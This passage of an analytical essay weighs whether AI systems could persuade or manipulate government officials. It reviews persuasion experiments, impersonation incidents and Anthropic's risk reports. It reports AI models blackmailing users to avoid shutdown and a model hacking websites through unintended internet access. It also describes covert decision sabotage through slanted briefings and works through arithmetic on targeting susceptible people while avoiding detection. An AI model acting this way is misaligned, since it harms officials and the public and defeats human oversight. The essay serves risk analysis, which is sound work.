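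Experiments have tested only part of this route. The AI bookseller and the assistants with hidden goals influenced people who asked for their advice, while eight weeks of hidden political arguments had almost no effect. No published study has followed an official who uses the same assistant for months on real decisions. The 2026 contests suggest that officials shouldn't rely on a feeling that something is wrong. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). Officials with expertise would presumably catch more false claims in their own field, but probably not in the other subjects they handle.

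Impersonators use the access and authority of someone the official already trusts. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, and that many of the targets were current or former officials. In July 2025, a State Department cable described an impostor who had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and had contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. A US official said the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

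These cases suggest that impersonation helps an attacker reach officials, since a foreign minister is much more likely to open a message that appears to come from Rubio than one from an unknown chatbot. But nobody is known to have done what the impostor wanted, so the cases aren't evidence of control. A skilled impostor might not need to argue well, because officials often act on a short request from a superior without asking for reasons. When there is time, an official can defend against this simply by calling back on a number she already has.

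*My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a forum post, concludes from an experiment that the most effective way to get someone to act is to blackmail or bribe them, because they don't have to believe in what they are doing. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report that AI models have blackmailed users in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down.

Blackmail is coercion, but the forum post treats it as a form of persuasion and infers that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion once it can find out people's secrets. Blackmail requires access to private files, which depends on computer security rather than eloquence. It also gives the victim a reason to go to the police, which persuasion does not, so it is riskier for a system that needs to stay hidden. It could still work on an official whom no argument would persuade.

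The last route is pressure through other people. An official may give way to her staff or her voters without changing her own view. If AI had asked the 10,000 or so Wisconsin voters who replied to its texts to sign a petition, and had done as well with them as with the paid participants in the petition experiments, it would have gained roughly 1,300 to 2,000 signatures. That might impress a town council, but a petition to the UK Parliament needs 10,000 signatures just to get a written response from the government.

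Fake supporters cost less than real ones. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts that posted in favor of letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that the posts persuaded anyone. They may still have influenced officials who took them as a sign of public opinion, but there is no evidence that any official did so.

The risk that an AI system influences a minister through her staff is harder to dismiss than the risk that it persuades her directly. The person who writes her briefings faces less public scrutiny than she does and probably uses AI more. If the system persuaded that person, the minister would also hear its argument from someone she trusts. None of the persuasion experiments measured what happens when the person persuaded passes the argument on, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain.

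### The arithmetic of many targets

Even a persuader who usually fails can succeed somewhere if it has enough targets. Suppose that 50 employees can each release a restricted file, and that an AI system has a 5% chance of persuading each of them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Now suppose that the system needs a majority of a nine-member board, all of whom start out opposed. If it has a chance p of winning over each member, its chance of getting at least five votes is

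P = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. With p = 30%, the system wins the board about 10% of the time. With p = 5%, it wins about once in 30,000 attempts. The same persuader that almost always gets the file almost never gets the board.

Few boards start out unanimous, however. If four members already favour the proposal, the system needs to persuade only one of the other five. Its chance of persuading at least one is 23% if it has a 5% chance with each member, and 83% if it has a 30% chance. Close decisions are therefore the most worrying, and their outcomes would also surprise outsiders the least.

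The assumption of independence is doubtful, because board members talk to each other, read the same documents and may use the same AI model. If people tend to be persuaded by the same arguments, having many targets adds less risk than the simple calculation suggests, and a committee gives much less protection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has found an argument that works on half of all people, and a 90% chance that its argument works on nobody. The average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of persuading at least one of the 50 employees falls from 92% to about 10%, and the chance of winning the board's vote rises from 0.003% to about 5%.

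The same applies to rules that require two people to approve an action. If two officials each have a 5% chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, both would give in only 0.25% of the time. But if both asked the same assistant whether to go ahead, and it gave them the same slanted advice, the second approval would add little protection.

Detection also changes the result. Suppose the system approaches people one at a time, that each approach has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of exposing the whole campaign, and that the system keeps going until one of these happens. Its overall chance of success is

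s / (s + d)

With s = 5% and d = 10%, that is 33%. An official who receives a strange request may well mention it to a colleague, so d could easily be higher than s. If the system instead approached all 50 people at once, somebody would almost certainly report it, but the file might already be gone. Reporting protects reversible decisions much better than irreversible ones.

A system that could pick out the most susceptible people would need fewer approaches. Suppose five of the 50 employees have a 32% chance of giving in and the other 45 have a 2% chance, which again averages 5%. If the system approached only those five, there would be an 85% chance that at least one gave in. With a 10% risk of exposure per approach, the chance that nobody reports anything would be 59%, compared with 0.5% if it approached all 50. This is probably the best argument for worrying about a persuader with a low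 average success rate. However, in the experiments on personalization, knowing more about a person before the conversation added very little to persuasion, so it isn't clear that a model could identify the right five.

The 5% is an assumption. We can't get it from experimental results, because an effect of 5 points on a 0–100 scale is not a 5% chance of getting someone to break a rule. For a stranger asking a regulator to approve a dangerous drug, the true figure might be 1%, or one in a million. At one in a million, even 50 targets would give a total chance of only about one in 20,000.

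### The case for worry

Between late 2022 and late 2025, AI went from being as persuasive as lay writers to being more persuasive than champion debaters. Such fast improvement is a good reason not to assume that its persuasiveness will stay at the 2026 level.

Part of this improvement can't continue for long, though, because the models' lead over the debaters came from writing more, and people can read only so fast. The AI already wrote about 1,800 words in a 14-minute conversation, and reading twice that would take 15 minutes at about 240 words a minute. If the number of claims explains the whole gap between the normal AI and the slowed one, doubling it would add about 2.6 points. Larger gains would have to come from better arguments, more conversations or a different method.

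Stronger systems might find such a method. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, without being able to predict how. Similarly, a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves will beat him. If they are right, neither the best human persuaders nor experiments on today's models show the limit of how persuasive AI could become.

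The argument is a fair objection to treating the 2026 results as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that much stronger persuasion is possible. A chess program wins because the rules of chess leave room for much better play, whereas even a perfect player can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. It is unclear whether persuading a general to launch missiles is more like chess or noughts and crosses. The answer depends on human psychology, however intelligent the persuader is. Yudkowsky and Soares' broader conclusion doesn't depend on persuasion, because a superintelligence could use other means.

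Some people expect AI to become much more persuasive because salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each have an unusual hold over some people, and an AI that combined all their methods might have a similar hold over nearly everyone. Sceptics reply that famous politicians rarely repeat their success in a different setting, which suggests that their success depended on time and place.

The 2026 experiments slightly favour the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders within the same group typically differed in skill by only about 0.7 points, and they couldn't detect any differences among the uncoached debaters. The experiments therefore showed little sign of rare talents that a model could copy. But they tested persuasion in 14-minute typed chats with strangers, which is not how cult leaders usually work, so they may have missed the kind of talent that matters.

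### The case against

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who sees good news in the 2026 experiments. If a model persuades by giving more facts, people are responding to evidence, and what someone can reasonably claim limits what people can be persuaded of. A persuader would struggle to produce 37 good facts in favour of an obviously terrible decision.

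In the same experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which suggests that listeners often failed to recognise bad facts. The need for evidence therefore limits an honest persuader much more than a dishonest one. It still gives officials some protection, because their staff can check claims if they have time and don't ask the same system to do the checking.

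Institutions add further protection, because most important decisions pass through several people, leave written records and allow appeals. These checks exist because lobbyists, blackmailers and spies have always tried to influence officials, and the checks also work against an AI that uses the same methods. They offer the least protection when one person can make an irreversible decision quickly and alone. A government could reduce the danger by allowing fewer such decisions, even if it doesn't know how persuasive AI will become.

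*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* objects that the truth doesn't reliably win arguments. People often fail to give up a false belief when many intelligent people they trust share it. If most of a minister's advisers rely on the same AI, checks that look independent might all depend on it. This is a serious objection to relying on advisers alone, but a weaker one to relying on courts and opposition parties, which have their own reasons to look for mistakes.

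### The prediction about self-interest

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that some outcomes contain a lot of unavoidable randomness, and that humans already perform tasks with such outcomes about as well as possible.

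Narayanan and Kapoor think most tests of persuasion measure the wrong thing because participants lose little or nothing by being persuaded. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured whether people believed a claim after a conversation, or gave a £20 bonus to charity. People often donate to charity voluntarily, so these tests don't show whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

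In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that events are already proving the prediction wrong. She cites the debates in which GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans. She also cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and a man whose AI companion may have encouraged him to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

Neither kind of evidence settles the matter. The GPT-4 debates were about questions such as school uniforms, and participants lost nothing by agreeing with the other side. The suicides and the assassination attempt involved terrible harm, but nobody can tell how much the chatbots contributed, and there is no comparison with a trained human. These cases are better evidence that long, private conversations with chatbots can be dangerous for vulnerable people. That danger extends to key decision-makers, who can also go through personal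 crises.

The 2026 contests between AI and professionals include the human comparison that these cases lack, and their results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. AI moved opinions 1.5 times as far as elite debaters did, which would have been impossible if human persuaders were already near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, but speed turned out to be the main source of AI's advantage in typed persuasion.

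But the contests didn't test the prediction itself. People give up nothing by changing their opinion about the monarchy, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus. The platform also disabled pasting, so the humans couldn't use the tools included in the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had also admitted that they weren't sure how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience.

The closest test so far may be the quiz in which participants earned money for correct answers. Claude led people to wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did, so it was better at getting them to act against their interest. But those persuaders were ordinary panel members without training, and the quiz takers didn't know they were harming themselves. It's unclear whether the prediction includes people who are tricked. If it does, the quiz is weak evidence against the prediction, but if it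 covers only people who understand how an action will harm them, there is hardly any evidence either way.

A fair test would offer equal rewards for success to AI and trained negotiators trying to persuade people to accept an offer clearly worse than the one they already had. Researchers could make the stakes meaningful by using a few hundred pounds per participant, and could compensate everyone afterwards. This would be much closer to a minister risking her career than a £1 donation is, though still very different.

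### What developers' risk reports assess

Some developers also directly consider AI influence over governments. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic goes further by describing how a model could influence official decisions. Anthropic's reports deal mainly with misalignment, which usually means a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Its *2025 pilot risk report* listed "decision sabotage within major governments" among nine pathways to catastrophe.

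The company's 2026 risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 describes this pathway in more detail. Anthropic is mainly concerned that a model could influence government actions in its own interest by shaping the information and ideas that reach decision-makers. Unlike winning a single argument, this would require a model in the role of trusted assistant to choose strategically what to show decision-makers and their advisers over many interactions, without being obvious enough to raise concerns. The report suggests that, apart from the use of models at AI companies, governments account for most of the risk.

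Anthropic considers three things that reduce the risk:

- It found no sign that the model has consistent goals that would lead it to attempt such sabotage. It rates this as a strong mitigating factor.
- Governments are cautious about new technology and would probably give the model limited access. It rates this as moderate.
- Officials might notice clumsy recommendations or suspicious reasoning. It rates this as weak, because the company has little ability to monitor how other organisations use its models.

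The assessment depends mostly on the model not trying to persuade officials, and none of these reasons is that officials would resist. Anthropic based its view of how the model would behave in government on "a few very lightweight assessments". It also couldn't test the model under realistic government conditions, which made it hard to rule out backdoors, hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in a model for later use.

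The argument about cautious governments may not last. Anthropic supports it partly by noting that AI models don't have a reputation for being highly reliable. As models improve, their reputation will too, and officials will have better reasons to rely on them. The argument is also weaker for military decisions, because the US armed forces already use AI widely, as oliviahelens points out.

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covered more capable models, still included the pathway. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online summary, the report's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to secretly undermine oversight. Several other claims depend on this one, because they rely on the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that none has occurred. That inference is reasonable for actions that leave traces in a company's own systems, but weaker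 for a slanted briefing in a ministry, which Anthropic would probably never see.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, so the higher rating isn't evidence that the company became more worried about persuasion.

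In his review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that dealing with the eight listed pathways doesn't rule out unlisted ones. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, and points to an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A developer that can miss this in its own tests is unlikely to notice a misleading summary given to a minister.

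A company that supplied a regulator's office with an assistant could secretly instruct it to favour the company's drugs. The model wouldn't need any goals of its own to do this, so Anthropic's strongest argument, that the model has no consistent goals, gives little reassurance about this simpler danger. The sponsored bookseller worked in much the same way, by following an instruction. Such behaviour might still count as misalignment in the August report, whose definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes conduct that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider unethical or illegal.
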